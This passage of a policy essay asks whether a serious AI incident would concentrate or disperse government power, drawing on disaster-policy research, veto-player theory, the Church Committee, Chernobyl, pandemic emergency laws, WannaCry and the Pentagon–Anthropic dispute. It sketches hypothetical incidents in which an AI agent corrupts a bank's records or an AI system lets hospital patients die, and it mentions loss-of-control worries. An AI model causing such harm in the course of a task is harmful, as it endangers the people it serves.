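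In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They see the appeal of restricting AI companies, which they call "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. Restrictions are also easy to impose, since a president can act alone. Resilience needs new laws, money, and cooperation between agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies, and they admit that the federal government is bad at this sort of work. They warn that a government that neglects resilience may be forced into harsher central controls later, which puts them surprisingly close to Posner and Vermeule on this point.

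Kapoor and Narayanan mainly reply that central controls won't achieve much. They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, and that a government seeking a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and require approval for new releases. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, supports the claim that the delay would be short. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, had abilities comparable to those of Mythos, and the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually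 undid those restrictions.

But a policy can fail and still be popular, at least for a while. Voters who demand a licensing system after an attack will not be put off by an estimate that it would gain only four months. The encryption case suggests only that controls may lose support once they have obviously stopped working or started to get in the way of business.

A better reply is that people can want strict rules without wanting a single rule-maker. Preemption of state laws was the least popular of the proposals AIPI tested, and a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that respondents opposed blocking state AI laws through the annual defence bill by three to one. Together with the Annenberg result, these polls suggest that many Americans want the federal government to lead without stopping the states from acting. A federal licensing law that left state laws alone would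 add a powerful regulator without removing the existing ones.

Buterin replies that whatever central power turns out to be necessary should be divided. If liability rules were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three new signatures every week, each from a different international body, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Exempting a favoured country or company would be impractical, and no single government would hold this enormous power over computing. Buterin regards the system as a stopgap, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

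Narayanan and Kapoor, who advocate dispersal, accept that open models and multiple regulators could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. An incident that looked like the start of a loss of control would therefore weaken support for dispersal among some of its current advocates. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States and the West must keep control of its direction.

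### What the view predicts

On the backlash view, the direction in which power moves after an incident depends on who was at fault. After an incident at a lab, that lab is likely to lose customers and legal freedom, and an agency that abuses its power is likely to lose some of its authority. On the concentration view, power moves towards the centre almost regardless of who was at fault, much as Kennedy's approval rose after the Bay of Pigs.

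The two views also differ on what happens to emergency powers. Higgs expects governments to keep part of what they take. Under the backlash view, legislators may let a power lapse entirely, or require a court's approval to use it, if voters come to see the power as the problem. The backlash view also predicts engineering changes that the ratchet doesn't cover, such as hospitals moving models onto their own machines.

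Timing makes the two views harder to compare. A president can sign an order within days, but a bank may need a year to replace a model its software depends on, and a bill to limit the order may take even longer. Control could therefore appear consolidated a month after an incident but dispersed three years later.

The two views would differ most about an incident involving a model that the government had reviewed before release. On the concentration view, Congress would decide the review was too weak and give the reviewers power to block releases. On the backlash view, voters would blame the reviewers as well as the company and look for someone else to review models.

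## The view that polarization and gridlock keep power from the centre

On both the concentration view and the backlash view, national politicians act after an incident. A third possibility is that Congress does nothing, because the parties disagree about what went wrong and each can block the other. Washington then gains no new power, which leaves room for a state legislature, a court or a foreign government to act on its own.

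### How an event becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how problems reach lawmakers in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the three streams of activity he described, which mostly run separately. The problem stream contains everything people want policymakers to notice. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, many of which specialists worked out years earlier. The politics stream contains the balance of parties, the demands of interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. A law becomes possible when its advocates join all three streams, and they usually have little time to do it.

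Suppose an AI agent corrupts the records of a large bank. Everybody notices the problem, but if nobody has drafted a workable bill, or the majority party thinks voters would punish it for passing one, the chance to change the law is lost.

Statistics alone rarely make a problem a priority. Kingdon thought that it often takes a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, a longtime scholar of disaster policy, made the idea precise enough to measure. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

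DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, tested the definition of a focusing event on Covid-19. The pandemic took up a great deal of Congress's time, but it built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. By early 2021 the researchers saw little sign of lessons that would carry over to the next outbreak. AI harms that accumulate slowly, such as a steady rise in fraud, would be poor focusing events for the same reasons.

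George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. The US constitution makes the House, the Senate and the president veto players. Each rejects a bill if it prefers current law.

Suppose AI policy is placed on a scale from 0, meaning no federal rules, to 100, meaning a federal licence for every model, with current law at 20. A Senate whose ideal is 40 will accept anything from 20 to 60, since every point in that range is at least as close to 40 as current law is. A House whose ideal is 60 will accept anything from 20 to 100. If only those two had to agree, they could pass any bill between 20 and 60. A president whose ideal is 25 will accept nothing above 30, which rules out most of those bills. If the president's ideal is 10 instead, none of them could pass.

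In Tsebelis's theory, an added veto point never makes change easier but sometimes makes no difference, although people often summarise him as saying that it always makes change harder. For example, a president whose ideal is 50 would accept anything up to 80, so the Senate would still set the limit at 60. Tsebelis says that the other players "absorb" such a player. The distance between players therefore matters as much as their number, which is how polarization enters the theory. An incident that moves the House from 60 to 80 and the president from 25 to 10 makes the House keener on new rules but leaves no bill that both would accept.

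The real Congress has further obstacles. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the deciding vote may belong to a senator well outside the majority party. Two thirds of both chambers can override a president's veto, but they seldom do. Tsebelis uses the theory to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes to health policy later passed. Removing a veto point can make laws much easier to pass. European governments stopped requiring unanimity on many subjects in 1987, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

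### One oil spill from start to finish

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The spill met every part of Birkland's definition. The damage was sudden and concentrated on one coastline, and legislators and the public saw the pictures of oiled birds at the same time, on the evening news.

Birkland (1997) recounts in *After Disaster* that Congress had been trying to pass a law on oil spills for fourteen years when the public's anger ended the deadlock. Members already had bills to work from, but they needed a reason to settle their differences over them.

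A new law needed approval from three veto points: the House and Senate, both controlled by Democrats, and the Republican president, George H. W. Bush. In Tsebelis's terms, the spill moved everyone's ideal point in the same direction, because few politicians wanted to defend the existing law. The Oil Pollution Act passed in August 1990 with no votes against the final version in either chamber.

One of the longest arguments during those fourteen years was about preemption. Oil and shipping companies wanted a single federal limit on what a spiller would have to pay, while coastal states wanted to keep their own stricter rules. The Act let the states keep them, and California passed its own spill law the same year. The federal government gained power over tankers without taking it from the states, so a national response need not rule out a dispersed one.

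### How often disasters change policy

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the famous example of a disaster that led to legislation, but most disasters have less effect. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a much weaker effect on legislation than the oil spill did. Its damage was hard to see, and the two sides of the nuclear debate were already entrenched.

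Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy buildings and kill people, but earthquakes have influenced state policy more often. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) lists sixteen measures that followed earthquakes between 1933 and 1994. Fourteen are Californian, including laws on schools, hospitals, bridges and building near faults. Only one is a federal statute, the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act of 1977. Two Californian laws of 1986 followed an earthquake in Mexico City, so a state may act on a disaster in another country. Birkland found only one hurricane with comparable influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992, after which Florida tightened its building code and set up a catastrophe fund.

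Birkland points to the large profession of seismologists and engineers that kept pressing for a national programme between earthquakes. Hurricanes had no equivalent lobby. Earthquakes also arrive without warning, which makes people dread them more, and they struck California repeatedly. The remedies were mostly engineering, whereas limiting hurricane damage means telling people where they can't build. The size of the disasters plays little part in Birkland's explanation. AI has plenty of experts with proposals ready, and an AI incident might well come without warning. But its damage could be scattered across the country, in which case no state would accumulate the experience that California had.

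The largest statistical test found no general link between disasters and reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries. Under a United Nations framework, governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers tested whether these scores improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters in the earlier period, relative to their own history.

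About three quarters of countries reported some improvement, but the correlation between improvement and disasters was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or number of events. Chile and Japan both had losses far above their long-run averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the sample, while Japan's did not change, even though its disasters included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima meltdowns.

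The result for Japan also shows the study's main weakness. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and kept most of its reactors shut for years, but a self-reported score for disaster preparedness doesn't capture those changes. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that governments may misreport, and that a national score can miss what households, towns and regions do after a disaster. The study is therefore decent evidence that a bad disaster does not reliably improve national disaster policy, but it can't rule out that the response happened elsewhere, which is what the gridlock view predicts.

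September 11 is the best counterexample to this view. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that local emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well, and that the failures were in intelligence, immigration and national security. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA, the federal emergency agency, into a new Department of Homeland Security, and federal officials began to treat a system that had worked from the bottom up as one they could command. When Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed New Orleans in 2005, blame was split among Louisiana's governor, the city's mayor and FEMA. The Bush administration then rewrote the national response plan with almost no input from state and local emergency managers, even though the divided blame should have been ideal for gridlock. States and cities kept the legal authority to manage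 disasters, but the federal government did more of the planning.

### How one event produces opposite laws

Polarization stops bills, and it can also lead the parties to favor different responses to the same event, because each has its own account of who caused the harm. Birkland's lecture gives rival accounts of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, each of which implies a different remedy or none: an act of God, a drunken captain, or interference by the government.

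Mass shootings are the clearest American case. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings draw attention but seldom lead to new policy. When an issue is this contested, advocates on every side rush to offer their own diagnosis, partly to keep their opponents from being heard. After the Uvalde school shooting in 2022, Senator Ted Cruz said that stricter gun laws could not have prevented the attack. Poliquin, who studies gun policy at UCLA, says a major national bill would probably need votes from at least ten Republican senators, many of whose constituents oppose gun control.

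State legislatures are more active than Congress. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills, 3,199 of which became law, in the fifty states over 25 years. It compares each state before and after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. Mass shootings account for only about 0.13% of gun deaths, but one mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in that state the next year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. The effect was larger when more people died and when television news covered the shooting more.

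Which bills became law depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting, on the reasoning that armed teachers or bystanders could have stopped the killer. Under Democrats, the number of laws loosening or tightening restrictions did not change significantly. Laws tightening restrictions increased significantly only after shootings that killed ten or more people, a finding based on eleven cases.

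The study therefore supports one half of the claim about opposite laws better than the other. It could use only 37% of the laws, because the paid readers who sorted them into tightening and loosening disagreed so often. It also compares the state where a shooting took place with other states, so it can't detect a nationwide reaction.

After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for wider background checks, six votes short of the 60 needed. By then, New York and Connecticut had passed strict new gun laws, and South Dakota had passed a law that let school districts arm their staff.

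An AI incident could divide the states in the same way. For example, foreign hackers could use an American company's model to shut down water treatment plants in several states. One party might blame the company for releasing the model and the White House for leaving safety tests voluntary. The other might blame the foreign government and say that regulation kept utilities from using AI to defend themselves. One state might then require audits of every advanced model, while its neighbour shields developers from lawsuits and pays utilities to buy AI defences. The power to write rules would have dispersed to both states, though only the first would have limited the labs.

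AI is so far less partisan than guns. The draft preemption bill of 2026 had a sponsor from each party, and many voters in both parties distrust AI companies. But trust in the government to regulate AI already rises and falls with the party in the White House. A serious incident would force politicians to name a culprit, which could create a partisan divide over AI.

### Whether divided governments really do less

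The gridlock view relies on the common belief that little gets done when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, as will be the case from January 2027. David Mayhew tested this belief in *Divided We Govern* (1991), which identified 267 important laws passed between 1946 and 1990. Congress passed about 12.8 of them per two-year term when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and about 11.7 when control was divided. Mayhew concluded from this small difference that divided control hardly mattered.

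Sarah Binder objected that Mayhew had counted successes without considering how much Congress was trying to do. Passing twelve important laws is a much better record when the country wants twenty than when it wants forty. In *Stalemate* (2003) and earlier work, she used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues on the national agenda, then calculated the share on which Congress failed to act. By that measure, divided government did produce more deadlock, as did a shortage of moderates and disagreement between the House and the Senate. Disagreement between the chambers may have mattered more than disagreement with the president.

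Both findings can be true. Mayhew's count suggests that a divided government could pass one major law after an incident, but Binder's ratio suggests that it would leave most of the new demands unmet. If Congress sets up mandatory incident reporting but can't agree on liability, audits, open-weight models or data centres, the states can still write their own rules on those four subjects.

The gridlock view is harder to defend in emergencies, because divided governments passed several of the largest crisis laws in recent American history. Democrats held the Senate when Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001. A Democratic Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue under a Republican president. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion, while Democrats controlled the House. Even on guns, Congress passed a modest law a month after the Uvalde school shooting,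 with the votes of fifteen Republican senators.

The theories can explain why these cases differ from Sandy Hook. In 2001, 2008 and 2020, leaders of both parties thought that doing nothing would be disastrous. Current law had suddenly become worse for everybody, so those who could block legislation would accept a wider range of bills. After Sandy Hook, many senators still preferred current law to the bill before them. A large and continuing AI attack would probably resemble the 2001, 2008 and 2020 emergencies. An accident that ended in a few days would look more like Sandy Hook, since legislators could do nothing without suffering immediate harm.

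### Doubts about an AI "warning shot"

People who worry about catastrophic AI often hope for a warning shot, an incident bad enough to frighten governments into action but not itself catastrophic. Some of the strongest advocates of halting AI development think this hope is misplaced. They have an interest in saying so because they want governments to act now, but their reasons fit the research on focusing events fairly well.

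They name several conditions that an incident would have to meet. It would have to come while there was still time to respond. People would have to feel it suddenly, since they get used to harms that grow gradually. It would have to surprise them enough to change their minds, and they would have to believe that AI caused it. Their anger would have to be directed at AI development and not only at whoever misused a model. Finally, somebody would need to have a respectable policy ready, which corresponds to Kingdon's policy stream.

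Few plausible incidents meet all of these conditions. An engineered pandemic would be terrifying, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it, just as they still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. The records of what a user asked a model might be spread across several accounts and companies, or might no longer exist. Governments would also want AI's help in finding vaccines, so a pandemic could easily lead to more funding for AI.

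A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to trace to AI, and people would readily feel its effects. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, Americans queued for petrol. But people have expected such attacks for years, and the natural response is to buy better defences, many of which will use AI. If the attack came during a war or a stand-off with another country, people would mostly blame the enemy.

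The cause of an AI incident may stay unclear for long enough to matter. Suppose an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment lets patients die in a dozen hospitals. One hospital reports a power failure, another a faulty software update, and a victim's relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators connect the cases, most people have settled on an explanation and moved on. On this account, the public will recognise the event as an AI incident only if somebody has spent years explaining the danger beforehand. Birkland makes a similar point about earthquakes, a subject that a profession kept under discussion between disasters.

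Another objection is that the idea of a warning shot is circular. By definition, a warning shot does limited damage, so anyone who already thinks the danger is exaggerated can describe the incident as a bug that engineers fixed. Repeated near misses may make people more confident, because nothing terrible happened.

Others reply that this expects too much from a single event. Policy tends to change little for long periods and then change quickly, and small accidents can be useful without frightening anyone. Air safety improved because investigators studied each crash in detail, not because each crash produced a political movement. DeLeo and colleagues similarly report that one disaster seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience, including that of neighbouring places, sometimes does. This evidence supports gradual regulation better than it supports a sudden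 transfer of power in either direction.

If the doubters are right, both of the earlier views overestimate how much an incident would change. But the doubters give no reason to expect dispersal. A confused public and a Congress that does not act would mostly suit the companies that already run the models.

### When nothing passes

Gridlock preserves whatever was there before. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that having many veto players makes it hard to change a country's existing policies, so it prolongs high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Many economists had thought that divided governments cause deficits.

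Current law lets private companies build and sell frontier AI models largely as they choose, and it lets states regulate them. A deadlocked Congress preserves both arrangements because it can't pass a licensing law to restrain the labs or a preemption law to restrain the states. Gridlock therefore protects the existing patchwork, but the patchwork grows only if another body acts.

State governments are well placed to act. In 2025 one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature in 38 of the 50 states. By Tsebelis's reasoning, a disciplined party in that position is close to a single veto player, so it can make large policy changes quickly. The partisan sorting that slows Congress therefore helps many states act quickly, and in different directions. Governors sometimes block their own party, as California's did in 2024 when he vetoed a safety bill aimed at the largest AI models.

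Gridlock in Congress can also centralize power. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to become more active and independent when legislators can't agree, and many of those bureaucrats work for the president. Once a president has used export-control law to cut off access to a model, gridlock protects that order too, because it has become part of the status quo. Opponents would need two thirds of both chambers to repeal it over a veto. The order is less secure than a statute, since a court could strike it down or the next president could withdraw it, but it might easily last for years.

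Power that reaches the states does not necessarily pass down to local governments. Luca and colleagues point out that in recent decades state legislatures have used preemption against cities, which now have little say over guns. Some local governments still resist, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. These resolutions have some force because gun laws depend heavily on local police and sheriffs. A town has no comparable influence over an AI model running in a distant data centre.

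## What happens when the state itself is blamed

According to the backlash view, a government will lose authority when voters blame it for a harm. Some governments have lost powers this way. Others have kept their powers but faced new limits on using them, or have lost nothing. The job of enforcing new limits has often gone to another office in the same central government.

### The Church Committee

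In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the US Army was secretly watching Americans. Army officers had infiltrated civil rights groups, posed as protesters against the Vietnam War and spied on members of Congress, according to the US Senate's *Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence*. The army quietly ended the programme, but nobody outside the army gained the power to prevent another.

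A larger scandal began in December 1974, when the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA appeared to have spied illegally on thousands of Americans (National Constitution Center, *Looking back at the Church Committee*). About five weeks later, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. For decades, federal agents had tapped telephones, opened mail and broken into the homes of people whom officials disliked (Lacy, 2019, *Curtailment of the National Security State*). The committee's April 1976 report, quoted by the US Capitol Visitor Center, attributed the abuses to a failure to apply constitutional checks and balances to intelligence work.

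The reforms followed that diagnosis. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) lists the main ones. President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required agencies to get a special court's approval for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

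The agencies could no longer act on a president's authority alone, because two committees and a court now had a say. All three were federal bodies, however, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) kept their staff, missions and equipment. The new court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, though officials also rewrote or withdrew weak applications before the judges ruled.

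The committees and the court still exist, but a later crisis weakened the limits. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without the court's approval. Newspapers revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of it. The NSA recovered some of its old freedom, as Higgs's ratchet would predict, but it still worked under more supervision than in 1970.

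### Chernobyl

Soviet citizens had nobody but the state to blame for Chernobyl, because state institutes had designed the reactor and a state ministry ran it. When it exploded in April 1986, officials told the public nothing for more than two days, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

After Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms allowed open criticism, anti-nuclear movements emerged in several Soviet republics. Ukrainian environmental activists first asked for political openness and a better quality of life, and their demands contributed to the democratic movement and then to the campaign for independence, according to the Forum for Ukrainian Studies' *The new path of Ukrainian eco-nationalism*. In Lithuania, thousands of protesters formed a ring around the Ignalina nuclear plant, whose two reactors shared Chernobyl's basic design, in September 1988, and Moscow halted work on a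 third reactor.

The political scientist Jane Dawson followed these movements in six places until 1995, using interviews and activists' archives. In *Eco-Nationalism* (1996), she argues that anti-nuclear protest was mainly a substitute for nationalism. People who could not yet safely demand independence could demand that Moscow stop building reactors near their homes. This would explain why the movements faded after 1991, when the republics were independent but most of the reactors were still running.

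The new governments' decisions about their reactors support Dawson. Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, when the country was short of energy. Lithuania kept getting most of its electricity from Ignalina. Baltic Worlds' *The country of mountains of black ash* describes how nuclear power went from being hated nationally to being prized, and reports Dawson's finding that the movement's leaders had never much wanted to close the plant. The European Union eventually made closure a condition of Lithuania's membership. In a 2008 referendum, about 89% of those who voted wanted to keep Ignalina running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

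*This Ain't Mere Eco-Nationalism* (2014) argues that Dawson underrates the Lithuanian Greens, who had roots in the country's culture. That may well be true of the activists, but many voters evidently feared the Ignalina nuclear plant less once it belonged to Lithuania.

The authority to run and regulate reactors moved from Moscow to Kyiv and Vilnius and, apart from the EU's condition, stayed there. Most restrictions on nuclear power itself did not last. It is hard to say how much of the transfer was due to Chernobyl, because Lithuanians also remembered the Soviet annexation of 1940 and the whole Soviet economy was failing. The accident gave the independence movements an early cause that people could support in public, but it did not break up the Soviet Union by itself.

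### Emergency health powers after 2020

Americans who turned against governors and health officers during Covid-19 blamed them for closing schools and businesses and for requiring masks and vaccines. Few Americans thought their governor had caused the pandemic. The closest parallel in AI would be anger at a government's response to an incident, such as an order to shut down a model that hospitals relied on.

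State legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority between January 2021 and May 2022 and enacted 191 of them, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023). Most of the new laws regulated particular measures such as vaccine requirements. Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited officials' emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health powers. Legislators overrode a governor's veto to pass seven of the 191.

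In *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, Davis, Dedon and colleagues sort the limits on emergency powers into several kinds. Some laws give the legislature oversight. In Kansas a council of legislators can now revoke a health order, and in Ohio the legislature can rescind one, after which the health department may not issue a similar order for 60 days. Other laws limit how long an emergency can last. Montana's governor gets 21 days unless legislators agree to more. Others take powers away from officials altogether. Texas gave its legislature alone the power to restrict businesses during a disaster, and North Dakota barred its state health officer from requiring masks.

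In most of these examples, power passed from a governor or health department to the same state's legislature. Local governments often lost power too. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that fourteen states limited the powers of the governor, state health officials and local officials, and 30 of the 191 laws stopped localities from taking some emergency measure. Kansas, by contrast, let counties issue weaker orders than the governor's.

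The limits have lasted for more than five years, and some states have added to them. In 2023, most bills against school vaccine requirements failed, and *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (2024) concludes that the trend had reversed. But in 2025 Kansas took away local health officers' power to limit public gatherings, again over a veto, and Utah and Montana also passed new limits. *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026*, from ASTHO, the association of state health officials, adds that when one level of government loses a power, other levels may keep it. Kansas's health secretary, for instance, can still order people into quarantine.

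By June 2026 more than half of the states had changed their public health powers, according to NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026). Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law, told NPR that the country is now in a much weaker position to handle a health emergency, while James Hodge, another specialist in the field, welcomed the added accountability. This fits poorly with the ratchet theory, because some governors and health officers came out of the largest emergency in decades with less legal authority than they had before.

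### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a hacking tool that the NSA had built for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool a month earlier.

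Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly blamed governments that hoard software flaws, and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Two senators introduced a bill to write into law the process agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying, but the bill did not pass. In November the White House published the rules for that process, which left the NSA running its secretariat. Two months later Congress renewed the agency's main foreign surveillance power for six years.

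The NSA had several advantages that Soviet officials lacked. Others were plausibly at fault, including the thieves who leaked the tool, the North Korean hackers whom Washington blamed for the attack, and the organisations that had not installed Microsoft's March patch. The agency never had to explain itself in public, because its hacking tools were secret. Much of the visible damage, such as cancelled operations in Britain, was also abroad, where the people affected could not vote in American elections.

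### Oversight at the centre or dispersal

Much of this history fits a rival reading, in which blame leads to reorganisation and closer supervision by the central government rather than dispersing power. The Church Committee fits it best. WannaCry led to even less change, only a published rulebook. Within each state, the health laws resemble the Church reforms because a committee of legislators watches over an agency, although the laws seem at first to challenge this reading. Only Chernobyl helped move power to different governments, and it did so while the Soviet Union was falling apart for other reasons.

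The rival reading is therefore mostly right about where power goes, but it understates what a new supervisor can do. If a health officer could once act alone to close every restaurant in a state and now needs legislators to agree, the legislature holds part of that power. By Tsebelis's reasoning, this matters only when the legislature disagrees with the health officer. A legislature run by the governor's allies might change little, although Ohio's Republican legislators passed their law over a Republican governor's veto.

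Power seems to move further when another government already has a claim to it. Soviet republics had their own parliaments, and state legislatures had written the emergency laws that governors were using. No American state had a foreign intelligence service that could take over from the CIA. AI falls between these cases. States already regulate civilian uses of AI and could add rules if a federal review failed, unless Congress preempted them, but they have no comparable claim over military uses.

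### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over a contract, not an accident. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

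Supply chain rules let a government protect its systems by excluding suppliers that might spy on or sabotage them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had used this power to punish a critic, Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". She cancelled the supply chain designation but, as MeriTalk notes, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

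Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, sets out the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. It left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

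The rulings concerned different laws, so one does not cancel the other, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. If judges who have studied the evidence can't agree whether a measure was a precaution or a punishment, the public probably won't either. People's trust in the government to regulate AI already depends heavily on their party, and the next company to face such an order will find it easy to argue that the order is political. The Stimson Center has raised the same suspicion about the June 2026 order on screening new models.

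But suspicion has not yet taken much power away from the executive. The Pentagon still has its second designation, and it replaced one large American developer with another. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would give judges more say over such designations, but this check would again come from within the federal government.

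### When an approved or military model does harm

Suppose federal reviewers examine a model and raise no objection, and six months later it helps criminals shut down a city's water supply. Under the present voluntary framework, officials could spread the blame much as the NSA did, by saying that the company built the model and that they had no power to block it. A government that takes more control over AI has fewer others to blame when something goes wrong. A mandatory licence, for example, would make it harder for officials to spread the blame, because the government would have formally approved the model.

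Reviewers would also have to explain why anyone should trust their next review. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Officials could use the same argument to excuse a missed danger, and critics to question whether the reviews are worth having.

Congress would probably start by supervising the reviewers. It might make them publish their findings, or create an inspector to check their work. It would be harder to take away the executive's power to review models, as some states took powers away from their health officers. A president could veto the bill, and Congress overrides vetoes much less readily than the legislatures of Kansas and Ohio did. A state could still set up its own review, which would disperse power over the rules.

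Harm done by the armed forces would be less likely to disperse control over AI. If a military AI system picked the wrong target in a foreign war, the evidence would be secret and the victims could not vote in American elections, so the aftermath might resemble WannaCry's. Officials would find it harder to blame the supplier for permitting the mission if it had agreed to all lawful uses, but they could still blame a faulty model. If the government used the same system to watch Americans at home, the Church Committee would be a better precedent, because the victims would be voters and Congress already has committees to investigate.

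Foreign governments that depend on American models are in some ways closest to the Soviet republics. They have their own parliaments but rely on a technology that a distant capital can largely control. If they blamed Washington for a disaster, they would be more likely to want control of AI themselves than to give it up, much as Lithuania kept the Ignalina nuclear plant after independence.

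## What the Snowden disclosures did to encryption and data location

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The disclosures showed foreign governments how much their dependence on American technology exposed them to surveillance. The first stories reported that a court had secretly ordered the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls, and that a programme called PRISM collected foreigners' emails and chats from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. Within months, newspapers also reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private cables between Google's data centres, and that the NSA had spied on the president of Brazil and the chancellor of Germany.

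The Snowden disclosures embarrassed the US government and the companies that held much of the world's data, as an AI incident might. Engineers responded by strengthening the encryption of messages, while some governments tried to keep data inside their borders.

### Who can read a message

Suppose Ana in Lisbon sends a message to Ben in Boston through a messaging company. Without encryption, anyone who taps a cable along the route can read it.

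With encryption in transit, Ana's phone and the company's server agree on a secret key, and the phone scrambles the message before sending it. The server unscrambles it, then scrambles it again with a different key for the trip to Ben. Somebody tapping the cable sees gibberish, but the company can read the message, and a court can order the company to hand it over. An intruder can also read it wherever the company's network is unencrypted. According to Ben Wizner, a lawyer for Snowden quoted in Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*, the NSA exploited this weakness by siphoning data from the few unencrypted points in companies' networks, even though it could also get customers' data through legal orders.

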